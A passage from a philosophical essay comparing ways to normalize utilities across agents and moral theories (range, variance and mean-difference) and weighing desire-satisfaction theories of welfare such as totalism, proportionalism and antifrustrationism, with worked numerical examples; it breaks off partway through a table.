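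The paper's informal account of say fits badly with using the largest gap. On that account, a theory can have more say than another by giving a second option a non-zero value, because it then has the same say over the first option and more say over the second. But when only the largest gap counts, a second option of the same value adds nothing to the distance. Anyone who accepts this account therefore has a reason to reject range normalization, but must still choose between the other measures.

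### Say as voting power

The second argument for variance normalization uses an idea from the study of elections. A person's voting power is the chance that their vote decides the result, assuming that all the ways other people could vote are equally likely. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord apply this idea to combined utilities. Suppose a planner has added up everyone else's utilities and now includes one more agent's with a tiny weight. This usually doesn't change which option wins, but it can if the top two are nearly tied.

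Suppose the other agents' combined margin is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 in favour of A to 10 in favour of B. A new agent prefers A by 2 units and has a weight of 0.01, so it shifts the margin by 0.02 towards A. This changes the result only if the others prefer B by less than 0.02, which happens with probability 0.02/20 = 0.001. The agent then gets A instead of B and gains 2 units, so its expected gain is 0.002.

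Now suppose that the agent prefers A by 4 units. It adds 0.04 to A's lead, so its chance of being decisive is 0.002. When it is decisive, it gains 4 units, so its expected gain is 0.008. Doubling the strength of its preference has doubled its chance of being decisive and quadrupled its expected gain. In general, if f is the probability density of the others' margin at a tie and w is the agent's weight, then for very small weights

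chance of being decisive ≈ f × w × |u(A) − u(B)|,

expected gain ≈ f × w × (u(A) − u(B))².

We then average over the pairs of options that might be the leading two. (A near-tie between three or more options is rare enough to ignore when the weight is tiny.) To give every agent the same chance of being decisive, we give everyone the same average gap between two options, which is mean-difference normalization. To give every agent the same expected gain, we give everyone the same average squared gap. That average is twice the agent's variance, so the result is variance normalization.

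MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to count expected gains, because the importance of the decisions an agent gets to settle matters. From a utilitarian standpoint, for example, deciding correctly about a pinprick matters much less than deciding correctly about whether a million people die. *Moral Uncertainty* presents both arguments and calls the one from voting power more compelling.

An expected gain has to be measured in some unit, and agents have no common one. The paper's solution is to measure each agent's gain on the scale the group uses to make its decisions. Doubling all of one agent's utilities doubles both its chance of being decisive and the size of each gain on that scale, so its expected gain quadruples. Only one scale for each agent therefore gives it the same expected gain as everyone else, and this is the scale that equalizes variance.

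The requirement that two agents have the same expected gain relies on the scale we are trying to justify, because we use that scale to compare their gains. Someone like Harsanyi, who believes that there are facts about how strongly people want things, would use those facts instead and might get a different answer. The version that counts only the chance of being decisive avoids this problem, since a probability doesn't need a unit. This favours mean-difference normalization, which MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord treat as the less natural result.

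Both results rely on assumptions about how little we know of the other agents' preferences and of the choices that will come up:

- The other agents' combined preferences don't favour any option in advance. Swapping the names of the options would leave all the probabilities the same.
- The others' combined utilities could take practically any values, and the probabilities vary smoothly, so a near-tie between two options can always happen.
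- The chance that an option is available doesn't depend on which other options are available.

There is also a technical condition that keeps the averages finite.

Real groups don't meet these conditions. In a town where nearly everyone strongly prefers clean water to dirty water, someone who cares about the water will almost never be decisive about it, whichever they prefer, but someone who cares about the colour of the town hall might be decisive if the others are evenly divided. Equal variance gives these two people equal influence on average over all the groups they might have belonged to, but not in that town. This is a reasonable idea of fairness, because otherwise someone's weight would depend on how many other people happened to agree with them. Börgers and Choo's separability axiom also rules out this dependence.

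The paper tentatively favors variance normalization because it is the only method that both arguments support, and because it follows from what its authors think is the most natural version of each. I would be cautious about counting the two arguments as independent confirmations, since each requires choosing a measure that involves squares.

 Each argument also yields a different method if we make a different choice at that point.

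Armstrong draws a more sceptical conclusion from the joint work. He reports that no method was clearly better than the others in every way, and that range normalization has the best formal properties. One of his objections to variance normalization concerns irrelevant information. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a group faces a choice that only Ann cares about or one that only Ben cares about, and the group settles on a policy in advance. Each choice has two options, worth 0 and 1 to the person who cares. Ann's expected utility is 0 under half of the possible policies and 0.5 under the other half, so its standard deviation is 0.25. The same is true of Ben's.

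Suppose that, if Ann's choice comes up, the group will first notice whether a distant star looks slightly redder or slightly bluer than expected. Nobody cares about the star, but a policy can now specify a different action for each colour. Ann's expected utility is 0 for a quarter of the policies, 0.25 for half of them and 0.5 for the remaining quarter. The standard deviation falls to about 0.18, so variance normalization raises her weight by 41%. Her range is still 0.5, so range normalization doesn't change her weight. We can avoid the problem by calculating the variance over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, instead of over policies, because the star doesn't change the probability of each level of utility.

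### Exaggerated preferences

If a group relies on reported preferences, people may be able to gain by misreporting them. Abram Demski, in a post excerpted in *Comparing utilities*, points out that range normalization rewards people for claiming that every outcome above some threshold is perfect and every outcome below it is terrible. Variance normalization discourages this because more extreme utilities have a larger variance and so get scaled down.

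Suppose Ann knows nothing about what others want. Her chance of changing the result between two options is proportional to the gap she reports between them, and her benefit from changing it is the true gap. Her expected benefit is therefore proportional to the sum, over all pairs of options, of the reported gap times the true gap. If she reports her true utilities of 1, 0.75 and 0, the sum is 0.0625 + 1 + 0.5625 = 1.625. If she pretends to like B as much as A, it is 0 + 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. Under range normalization, lying therefore raises her expected benefit by about 8%. Under variance normalization, we also divide by the standard deviation of the utilities she reports, which is 0.425 if she is honest and 0.471 if she lies. Lying then lowers her expected benefit by about 3%.

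This protection depends on people agreeing about which outcomes are likely. If Ann learns that C has no chance of winning, she can report 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C. After variance normalization, the gap between A and B is then about four times as large as if she had reported honestly. Demski says the voting theorist Jameson Quinn strongly warned that people's beliefs differ a lot in practice, which makes the strategic voting this method encourages particularly bad. This led Demski to think that range normalization was probably better in practice. These problems matter less to a planner who already knows what the agents want.

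### Whether fairness is owed to theories

Sepielli objects that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If one theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, we should represent it that way, even if the theory then rarely affects what we do. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare, but they reply that equal say is still relevant if we want to stop a very improbable theory from dictating our choices, or if theories don't really compare at all.

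*Moral Uncertainty* gives a fuller version of the second reply. It applies variance normalization only to theories for which there is no fact about how their units compare, so it makes no sense to object that one theory really has higher stakes than another. We still need some way to decide, and giving the theories equal say avoids favouring any of them. Because this argument rests on neutrality, it doesn't assume that anyone can be wronged.

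For people, equal variance, like equal range, makes more sense as a fair procedure than as a claim about how strongly they want things. This leaves open whether we owe this kind of fairness to an agent as simple as a thermostat.

Applying the method to people also raises a problem, because the variance of someone's utilities depends on how likely each outcome is, and people disagree about that. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that anyone combining people's preferences already has to choose one set of probabilities for everyone. This is because, if people disagree about probabilities, no group ranking can both be coherent and always respect unanimous preferences.

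### A party that loses from cooperating

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents so far apart in the universe that they can never affect each other. They might still cooperate, because an agent that helps others has evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same. To get all the possible gains from cooperation, they have to maximize the same weighted sum of utilities, so they need to agree on the weights. Treutlein argues against using variance normalization to set the weights, because it can leave one party worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

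In his example, player 1 can keep what it has or make a concession, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises player 2's by 3. Player 2 can take its usual action or an alternative that is worse for both of them.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Usual action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps | Alternative | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Concedes | Usual action | −1 | 3 | 2 |
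| Concedes | Alternative | −4 | 2 | −2 |

Without cooperation, player 1 keeps what it has, player 2 takes its usual action, and both get 0. To normalize their utilities, Treutlein treats the four outcomes as equally probable. Player 1's average is −2, and its gaps from the average are 2, −1, 1 and −2. Player 2's average is 1, and its gaps are −1, −2, 2 and 1. Both sets of squared gaps add up to 10, so both variances are 2.5. (Treutlein gives the variance as 10, which is the sum of the squares, not their average, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) Because the variances are equal, the players' utilities can be added without rescaling, and the largest sum is 2. Player 1 should therefore concede and get −1, while player 2 takes its usual action and gets 3.

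Treutlein concludes that player 1 would refuse, since a rational agent won't join a compromise it expects to lose from. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which never leaves a party worse off than it would be without an agreement.

Player 2's four utilities are player 1's with 3 added to each, so every method in the earlier table, not only equal variance, gives the two players equal weights and requires player 1 to concede. The sum would favour player 1 keeping what it has only if player 1 counted more than three times as much as player 2.

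The example is also an odd test of a compromise, because player 1 can't do better than 0, so no deal could benefit both players. But suppose we add a third action for player 2 that leaves it 1 unit worse off than its usual action and makes player 1 better off by 0.5. If player 2 takes this action and player 1 concedes with 40% probability, player 1 expects 0.1 and player 2 expects 0.2, so both gain. Under variance normalization over the six outcomes, player 1 should still concede and player 2 should still take its usual action, which again leaves player 1 with −1. Treutlein's objection therefore holds even when a mutually beneficial deal exists.

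Whether this counts against variance normalization depends on who is using it. Agents that are free to walk away need a reason to take part, and the method may not give them one. A third party who gives equal weight to both players' preferences has no reason to guarantee that each player gains. The third party would prefer that player 1 lose 1 unit if player 2 gains 3, and on any view that adds up utilities, one agent should sometimes lose so that another can gain more.

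A method that makes everyone worse off would be harder to defend. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows that variance normalization can do this if we calculate the variance separately for each decision. In his example, someone has 50% credence in each of two moral theories and is about to learn something that will favour one of them. Suppose it will raise her credence in that theory to 60%. She will then choose between going up, which is worth 5 according to the favoured theory and 1 according to the other, and going down, which is worth 4 according to both.

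With only two options, equal variance gives both theories the same gap between the options, so she follows the theory with more credence and goes up. But whichever theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the new information will favour it, so the expected value of her plan according to that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Both theories give always going down a value of 4, so her plan is worse according to both.

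Something similar can happen with agents. Suppose three agents face three decisions. In each one, two agents would gain 1 unit each from a proposal and the third would lose 3, with a different agent losing each time. If we normalize within each decision, each proposal passes by two votes to one. After all three decisions, each agent has gained 2 units and lost 3.

Calculating the variance over all three decisions together avoids this, because each loss then comes out three times as large as each gain. Gustafsson objects to this kind of solution because options that someone can no longer choose would affect what she should do now. The objection seems weaker for agents, because the other decisions affect the current one only by showing how much each agent has at stake in it, and a common scale needs that information.

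## Adding up satisfied desires or taking the share that is satisfied

Range normalization and variance normalization start from an agent's utilities for whole outcomes, whereas desire theories of welfare start from the separate things an agent wants. On these theories, an agent's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied, so their defenders have to explain how satisfied and unsatisfied desires combine into one level of welfare. Depending on how they combine, an agent that has achieved three of its four goals is doing better or worse than an agent that has achieved its only goal.

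Some philosophers also think desires are easier to compare across people than preferences are. A preference relates two options, such as tea and coffee, whereas someone can want tea, strongly or weakly, without comparing it to anything else. In *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being* (2021), Jacob Barrett restates his argument that people who think welfare depends on a person's own attitudes should adopt a desire theory, because this avoids the conceptual problem of comparing welfare across people. We would still have the practical problem of finding out how strong each person's desires are.

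The basic claim of a desire theory is that having a desire satisfied is better for you than having the same desire frustrated. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, points out that this claim doesn't settle whether gaining a new desire or losing an old one is good, bad or neutral, and doesn't determine anyone's level of welfare.

### Four principles

Hemmerich sets out four ways to calculate a level of welfare, W. D(x) is the strength of an agent's desire for x, and S(x) is the degree to which that desire is satisfied, from 0 to 1. Σ is the sum over everything the agent desires.

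- Totalism takes the sum of the strengths of the satisfied desires: W = Σ D(x) S(x).
- Proportionalism takes the share of the agent's desires, weighted by strength, that are satisfied: W = Σ D(x) S(x) / Σ |D(x)|.
- Differentialism subtracts the strengths of the unsatisfied desires from the strengths of the satisfied ones: W = Σ D(x) S(x) − Σ D(x) (1 − S(x)).
- Antifrustrationism counts only the unsatisfied desires, as losses: W = −Σ D(x) (1 − S(x)).

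Suppose every desire has a strength of 1, the one-goal agent has achieved its goal, and the four-goal agent has achieved three of its four.

| | One-goal agent | Four-goal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 1 | 3 |
| Proportionalism | 1 | 0.75 |
| Differentialism | 1 | 2 |
| Antifrustrationism | 0 | −1 |

The four-goal agent is better off on totalism and differentialism, and worse off on proportionalism and antifrustrationism.

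By giving every desire a strength of 1, we have assumed that the two agents' desires are comparable and equally strong. If the one-goal agent's desire had a strength of 5, totalism would put it ahead by 5 to 3. Most of these principles therefore need an exchange rate between agents and can't replace one. Proportionalism doesn't need one, because multiplying all of an agent's strengths by the same number leaves its share unchanged. We only need to know how strong its desires are relative to each other, which we can infer from its choices between gambles. The same choice came up in Hausman's argument, where the extent of someone's satisfaction could be measured as a share or as an amount.

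Totalism, differentialism and antifrustrationism rank outcomes in the same order when we add up welfare across agents, as long as no agent gains or loses a desire. Let T be the total strength of an agent's satisfied desires and K the total strength of all its desires. Welfare is then T on totalism, 2T − K on differentialism, T − K on antifrustrationism and T/K on proportionalism. Each agent's K is the same in every outcome, so it cancels when we compare outcomes on the first three principles. Proportionalism can give a different order because it divides each agent's T by that agent's own K.

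Aversions complicate the formulas. Hemmerich allows an aversion to be treated as a desire with negative strength, so that getting what you are averse to lowers T. On proportionalism, someone whose only attitude is an aversion, and who gets what they are averse to, is at −1, the lowest possible level. If they then form an equally strong desire that goes unsatisfied, they rise to −0.5, which is hard to believe. On differentialism, forming an aversion to blue apples makes you better off, since you won't get any. Treating the aversion as a desire not to eat blue apples avoids negative strengths, but that desire is satisfied as soon as you have it, so your welfare still goes up.

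### When the share matches range normalization

Proportionalism gives the same numbers as range normalization in a common kind of case. Suppose an agent's utility for an outcome is the total strength of the desires satisfied in it, as it is for the four-goal agent. If all the strengths are positive, and the desires could all be satisfied together or all fail together, the best outcome has a utility of K and the worst has a utility of 0. An outcome in which the satisfied desires have a total strength of T then has a normalized utility of

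(T − 0) / (K − 0) = T/K,

which is the proportionalist's formula. Someone who thinks welfare is the share of desires satisfied and someone who thinks fairness requires equal ranges will therefore treat these agents alike, for quite different reasons.

The two scores no longer match if some desires exclude each other. Suppose two of the four-goal agent's goals are for a certain statue to be entirely blue and for it to be entirely green. The agent can then achieve at most three goals. If it achieves three, it scores 1 after range normalization, because that is the best it can do, but 0.75 on proportionalism.

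It also fails if a desire is sure to be satisfied. If the agent will achieve one of its goals whatever happens, its utilities run from 1 to 4. Achieving three goals then gives it (3 − 1) / (4 − 1), or about 0.67, after range normalization, and still 0.75 on proportionalism. A goal that succeeds in every outcome has no effect on the range, but proportionalism counts it as part of what the agent wants. (Aversions cause less trouble. An agent with one desire and one aversion, each of strength 1, has a proportionalist scale from −0.5 to 0.5, so the gap between best and worst is still 1.)

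### Gaining and losing desires

The four principles differ most when people gain or lose desires. If you introduce a friend to a hobby that they come to love, you seem to have done them some good, even if they had no earlier wish that the hobby satisfies. Totalism and differentialism can explain this, because both hold that a new satisfied desire raises welfare by its strength. A new satisfied desire doesn't change welfare under antifrustrationism, and under proportionalism it helps only people who have some unsatisfied desire, since nobody's share can be higher than 1.

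New desires that go unsatisfied are a harder case for totalism. If someone with fifty satisfied desires gains ten more that will never be satisfied, their welfare on totalism stays at fifty. This conflicts with the idea that gaining an unsatisfied desire is bad for you and losing one is good for you, which Hemmerich, following Willem van der Deijl and Huub Brouwer, calls the "Epicurean intuition". Differentialism and antifrustrationism imply this idea, as does proportionalism for anyone whose welfare is above zero.

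The standard objection to proportionalism is based on cases of depression. Hemmerich's example is Anna, who has lost every desire except the desire to lie in bed all day, which she does. Anna gets the highest possible score on both proportionalism (1) and antifrustrationism (0). On totalism and differentialism, her welfare is positive but small.

After the one-goal agent succeeds, it and Anna each have one desire, which is satisfied. If it is absurd to give Anna the maximum welfare score, we need a reason to give it to the one-goal agent. The obvious reason is that Anna is miserable, or has lost interests she used to value, while an agent that only ever wanted a lighthouse to stay lit has lost nothing. But a proportionalist who gives this reason accepts that welfare depends on more than the share of present desires that are satisfied.

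Totalism and differentialism handle Anna's case better because they imply that new satisfied desires would improve her life. Hemmerich's main objection is that they make it too easy to become better off. He calls a desire trivially satisfied if it is already satisfied when you form it. At 80, Gertrude forms a desire to live past 70, but feels no gladness or gratitude about having done so. She then forms desires to live past 65, 60 and 55. Each of these desires makes her better off on totalism and differentialism, and also on proportionalism unless her share of satisfied desires is already 1.

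One might reply that desires like these don't count. Hemmerich considers several ways to exclude them:

- We could count only desires that would survive full information and careful reflection, but Gertrude's would.
- We could count only desires about one's own life, but hers are about her own life.
- We could exclude desires that are satisfied from the start. But suppose Dorothy forms a strong desire to live to more than 50. If she forms it a second before her fiftieth birthday, it counts, and if she forms it on the birthday itself, it doesn't. That seems arbitrary.
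- We could also exclude desires that are almost certain to be satisfied later. But then you gain nothing from eating your favourite lunch if you were always going to get it.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, offers a more principled restriction. He separates two senses of wanting something, being disposed to try to get it and finding it genuinely attractive, and thinks that only the second matters for welfare. This rules out, for example, a desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur. Hemmerich answers that someone can be genuinely attracted to something that is already the case, such as the truth of a beautiful equation. The restriction is also hard to apply to the one-goal and four-goal agents, because we know them only through their choices, which show what they are disposed to pursue rather than what attracts them.

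Trivially satisfied desires cause a different problem when agents' interests conflict. Suppose the four-goal agent acquires 96 new desires, each of strength 1 and each for some truth of arithmetic. Under totalism, its welfare rises by 96, but achieving its fourth goal still adds 1, as before. Under proportionalism, its welfare rises from 0.75 to 0.99, and achieving the fourth goal now adds 0.01 instead of 0.25. Proportionalism thus gives less weight to everything the agent could still achieve, merely because it has acquired desires about arithmetic. Range normalization avoids this because the new desires are satisfied in every outcome.

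Hemmerich uses another case against antifrustrationism. Beth is in prison and strongly wants to be free. She could escape through a tunnel and would probably succeed, or she could take a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom for good. It seems absurd that the pill is better for her, but antifrustrationism implies that it is, because only the pill is sure to get rid of the unsatisfied desire.

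Hemmerich thinks none of the other principles has this implication, but proportionalism sometimes does. Suppose Beth's desire for freedom has a strength of 10 and her other desires have a total strength of 20, of which 19 is satisfied whether or not she is in prison. The escape has a 90% chance of success. The table gives her expected welfare.

| | Pill | Escape attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 19 | 28 |
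| Proportionalism | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Differentialism | 18 | 26 |
| Antifrustrationism | −1 | −2 |

On proportionalism, the pill is better whenever the share of Beth's other desires that are satisfied is greater than the chance that her escape succeeds. So the larger that share, the stronger the case for making her stop wanting to be free. On differentialism, the pill is better if the escape is more likely to fail than to succeed, and on totalism it is never better.

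According to *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being*, Van der Deijl and Brouwer object that no desire theory plausibly handles the gain and loss of desires. Barrett replies by defending totalism. Hemmerich argues that looking for a fifth principle probably won't help. Anna has no unsatisfied desires, so only new desires could make her better off. Unsatisfied new desires won't, so her life can improve only if satisfied new ones count. A principle therefore has to accept either that Anna's life can't improve or that Gertrude's improves each time she thinks of another birthday.

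### The moral ledger

There is a serious argument for antifrustrationism, even though it looks implausible in Beth's case. The philosopher Peter Singer used to hold that satisfying preferences is what matters morally, and that killing a person is wrong mainly because people want to go on living. H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, asked why someone's frustrated desire to live couldn't be outweighed by the preferences of a new person created to take their place.

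Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, argues that satisfying an existing preference is good, but that creating a preference and then satisfying it is in itself neither good nor bad. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there will be plenty of water to drink. People do take a walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner, but Singer thinks they do so for the pleasure, which they already wanted. He compares a new preference to a debit in "a kind of moral ledger", and satisfying the preference merely cancels the debit.

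Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, named antifrustrationism and argued that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and having no preference are equally good. In one of his examples, which appears in Dietz (2023), *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. It's hard to believe that we have done her a favour, but totalism and differentialism imply that we have, and that the stronger her wish, the larger the favour.

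The ledger also explains a common view about having children. Most people think it wrong to create a child who will be miserable and die young, but don't think anyone has a duty to create a happy child. On Singer's account, the miserable child's unsatisfied preferences are debits that nobody can cancel, while satisfying the happy child's preferences cancels their debits, so creating the happy child is neutral.

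The trouble is that nobody satisfies all their preferences. As Singer admits, even the best life that anyone can realistically hope for leaves a small debit, so it would have been better if none of us had been born. Fehige accepts this conclusion. Singer once suggested avoiding it by setting a baseline, L, of tolerable frustration, which gives

W = L − Σ D(x) (1 − S(x)).

With L = 2, the four-goal agent with one goal unachieved has a welfare of 1 instead of −1. Singer conceded that this baseline seems ad hoc. Since L is a constant, it matters only when our choice affects who exists.

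McMahan (2025), in *Are animals*, argues that the ledger fits only some desires. Bernard Williams called a desire conditional if satisfying it matters only if you are going to stay alive, and categorical if it gives you a reason to stay alive. Thirst is usually conditional, so satisfying it may do no more than remove a lack. Wanting to finish a book or raise a child can give you a reason to stay alive, so satisfying that desire may do more. McMahan argues that because we are all born without desires, we acquired every desire we ever satisfy. If acquiring and then satisfying a desire only returned us to neutral, nothing we achieved could be positively good for us, and no life could be worth living. Fehige would accept some of this, but it is a lot to accept in order to get the right answer about Kate's tree.

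In 2011 Singer added a second kind of value, which doesn't depend on preferences and includes happiness, love and knowledge. Having children is then permissible if the happiness in their lives outweighs the desires they can't satisfy. McMahan replies that if happiness can outweigh frustrated desires, the happiness of enough new people could also outweigh an existing person's desire to live. Singer introduced the ledger to avoid that implication. But if happiness can never outweigh frustrated desires, it is wrong to have children.

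The second kind of value also makes it harder to measure welfare. Singer acknowledges giving up an advantage of single-value theories, which don't have to explain how to trade one value against another. *Well-being, Ill-being, and everything in between* (van der Deijl-Kloeg, 2025) similarly concludes that theories with one basic good have a clear advantage in accounting for degrees of well-being. With two kinds of value, we would need an exchange rate within each agent as well as one between agents.

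### Satisfying existing desires or acquiring satisfied ones

Dietz calls a desire theory proactive if acquiring new satisfied desires benefits people, and reactive if people benefit only from the satisfaction of desires they already have. The political philosopher Brian Barry drew this contrast in 1989 by adapting a slogan from population ethics, that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people. Barry's version is "We are in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires." Fehige's essay in *Preferences*, a volume he edited with Ulla Wessels, applies the same thought to people who might never exist.

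The two questions are separate, since someone could deny that Kate's new wish benefits her and still think it good to create a happy person, but the arguments about them are similar. Dietz gives three main arguments for the proactive view. First, a person's life seems to lack something if they care about hardly anything. Second, if giving someone a frustrated desire harms them, giving them a satisfied one should presumably benefit them. Third, the view can explain why death is bad for a newborn baby or a heartbroken lover, who may have no present desires about the distant future but would later form many and satisfy them.

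Dietz, however, observes that changing your desires to fit the world can seem like cheating, just as it would be cheating to change the world to make your beliefs true. If a hypnotist or a mad neurosurgeon gave a person new desires, she might then get everything she wanted, but her present self could reasonably see that life as alien to her.

He then argues that it's surprisingly hard to turn the reactive view into a theory of welfare. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, buying her the book now would. A friend who knew about the hypnotist's plan would also do her good by ordering the book in advance. So the new desire seems to count, although the reactive view was meant to exclude it.

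Antifrustrationism gives both results, because the hypnotist creates a debit and whoever provides the book cancels it. But Dietz thinks it departs from the spirit of the reactive view, which was supposed to start from what people care about. Antifrustrationism instead treats frustration as an objective evil that we should avoid whether or not we care about avoiding it.

Dietz's own best attempt makes welfare depend on who is judging it. A desire doesn't count from the point of view of someone whose present choice determines whether it will exist, but it does count from everyone else's. So the hypnotist can't claim to benefit the woman by giving her a satisfied desire, but her friend does benefit her by ordering the book. A drawback is that the same life can go well from one person's point of view and badly from another's. This would be awkward for a planner who wanted a single scale for several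 agents, because the scale would change whenever the planner became able to alter what one of them wanted.

Dale Dorsey argues that the reactive idea belongs in a theory of what we have reason to do for our own sake, not in the theory of welfare. *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) discusses Dorsey's example of Faith, an Air Force pilot who wants to become an astronaut. She can take the final tests, which she would pass, or take a pill that replaces her desire with an equally strong desire to remain a pilot. Either option would leave her with one satisfied desire of the same strength, so her welfare seems to be the same, yet most people think she should take the tests. Dorsey answers that her reasons depend on what she wants now, not on how much welfare she would end up with. Yu objects that we sometimes have reason to change what we want. For example, a man who longs to be taller but can't be would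 be better off if he came to like his height.

Yu thinks the ordinary desire theory can explain Faith's case, because a real person in her position would also want to keep the desires central to her identity and not have her mind changed artificially. This explanation is plausible for Faith, but it won't work for the one-goal agent, which has no other desires. Suppose someone could make that agent stop caring about the lighthouse and want the sun to rise instead. If the new desire is as strong as the old one, the agent's welfare on totalism after the sunrise is the same as if the lighthouse had stayed lit. But the agent would resist the change if it made the lighthouse more likely to go dark. Maximizing an agent's welfare can therefore conflict with giving weight to its preferences, and a view that gives weight to preferences as such has to decide whether the agent's present objection counts.

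### Desires about a whole life

Derek Parfit had already raised a version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined giving someone an addictive drug that makes them wake up every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which they can always satisfy at once. The drug has no other effects, pleasant or unpleasant. Theories that add up satisfied desires, which Parfit called summative, imply that the drug makes this person's life better. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood defends desire theories against objections of this kind, arguing that artificially aroused desires either aren't really defective or are defective in a way that the theory can accommodate.

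Parfit's alternative was a global theory, which counts only desires about one's whole life or about a part of it "considered as a whole". Most people would rather not live as an addict, even with a guaranteed supply, so on a global theory the daily satisfactions don't make the addict's life better. *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that theories that equate welfare with overall life satisfaction are really global desire theories.

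Hemmerich points out that counting only global desires, those about a person's life as a whole, doesn't replace the four principles. We still have to add up the satisfied global desires or take the share that is satisfied. The restriction doesn't exclude trivially satisfied desires either, since Gertrude's desire to live past 70 is about her life as a whole.

A global theory also leads back towards utility functions. If an agent's ranking of whole lives is what counts, we again need a normalization rule unless we can compare the strength of such rankings directly.

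## Does having more goals add weight?

Suppose the one-goal agent's success counts 1 on the common scale. If we add up satisfied desires and treat all five goals as equally strong, each of the four-goal agent's goals also counts 1, so that agent has four times as much at stake. If we give every agent the same range, the four goals share a total of 1, so each counts 0.25. Equalizing the variance, the median deviation or the mean difference gives each goal a weight between 0.25 and 1.

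### One goal against four

The comparison is simplest if every goal, including the one-goal agent's, has an independent 50% chance of success.

The four-goal agent's utilities run from 0 to 4 and the one-goal agent's from 0 to 1, so under the range rule we divide the four-goal agent's by 4.

The variance rule uses each agent's standard deviation. The one-goal agent averages 0.5 and always ends up 0.5 above or below that, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The four-goal agent achieves two goals on average. Of its sixteen equally likely combinations, two are 2 away from the average (all four goals, or none), eight are 1 away, and six are exactly on it. The average squared gap is (2 × 4 + 8 × 1) / 16 = 1, so the standard deviation is also 1, twice the one-goal agent's. Halving the four-goal agent's utilities makes the standard deviations equal. Each goal then counts 0.5, and all four together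 count 2.

The other two rules work the same way. The average gap from the median and the average gap between two random outcomes are both 0.5 for the one-goal agent. For the four-goal agent, they are 0.75 and about 1.09.

| Quantity made equal | Weight of each of the four goals | Four-goal agent's total stake | Goals at risk that match the single goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (every goal counts 1) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
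| Median deviation | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.5 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 1.83 | 2.2 |
| Range | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

Under median deviation, each of the four goals weighs less than the single goal, but any two together outweigh it. Under mean difference, two together fall just short, at 0.91, and three are needed to outweigh it.

The top row assumes that the five goals are equally strong, which the agents' choices can't show. Without some such assumption, counting satisfied goals is a poor guide even within one life. Greaves and Lederman give the example of a person who strongly wants a good job and weakly wants a new bicycle. Getting either one satisfies one desire, so they count as equal improvements whether we use the number or the percentage of satisfied desires.

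### The square root of the number of goals

When goals succeed or fail independently, their variances add. A goal that counts 1 and has a 50% chance of success has a variance of 0.25, so n such goals have a variance of 0.25n and a standard deviation of 0.5√n. Variance normalization divides everything by √n to bring the standard deviation to 0.5. Each goal then counts 1/√n, and the total stake is n × 1/√n = √n.

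An agent with 100 goals therefore has a total stake of 100 if each goal counts 1, 10 under variance normalization and 1 under range normalization. To match the stake of an agent with one goal, it needs one goal at risk in the first case, ten in the second and all 100 in the third. Under variance normalization, the number of goals that must be at risk rises with the total, but their share of the total falls: two of four goals, or 100 of 10,000. Under the median-deviation and mean-difference rules, the total stake also grows roughly with the square root of the number of goals, n, at about 1.25√n and 0.89√n respectively when n is large.

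Few agents care equally about everything they want. If an agent's goals have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on relative to each other, its total stake under variance normalization is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

If an agent's four goals have strengths 10, 1, 1 and 1, variance normalization gives it a total stake of 13 / 10.15, or about 1.28, of which the main goal counts for 0.99. This treats the agent almost as if it had only one goal, which seems right because the other three are so much weaker. Under range normalization the main goal counts for 10/13, or 0.77, so even weak goals noticeably reduce its weight.

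### A larger stake with an equal say

The variance rule gives the four-goal agent twice the total stake of the one-goal agent, but it still gives the two agents an equal say. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that if we also set every agent's average to zero, variance normalization produces z-scores, which statisticians use to compare quantities with no common unit. The one-goal agent's z-scores are −1 and 1, and the four-goal agent's are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The two results are consistent because the four-goal agent's scale is twice as long, but that agent is at one end or the other only one time in eight, whereas the one-goal agent always is.

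Suppose a planner must choose between two outcomes picked at random. The one-goal agent prefers one of them half the time, and the gap is always 1. The four-goal agent prefers one of them 73% of the time, but the gap is usually a single goal, which counts 0.5. The average squared gap, counting ties as zero, is 0.5 for both agents. On the argument from voting power, a little extra weight would therefore be worth the same to both, which is how MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an equal say.

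By the same measure, counting every goal as 1 gives the four-goal agent four times as much say as the one-goal agent, and range normalization gives it a quarter as much. Anyone defending either rule would have to reject the measure, for example because the measure compares gains on the scale it is meant to justify.

Variance normalization gives the one-goal and four-goal agents an equal say, but the four-goal agent loses most of their conflicts. The two agents want different outcomes in about 18% of the planner's choices. In 60% of these conflicts, the four-goal agent stands to gain only one more goal, and it loses. In another 30% it stands to gain two, and the agents tie. It wins the remaining 10%. The four-goal agent makes up for its losses in the half of all choices where the one-goal agent is indifferent, because it then always gets what it wants.

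The next table shows how each agent does on average if the planner settles ties with a coin.

| How the planner chooses | One-goal agent's chance of success | Four-goal agent's average number of goals |
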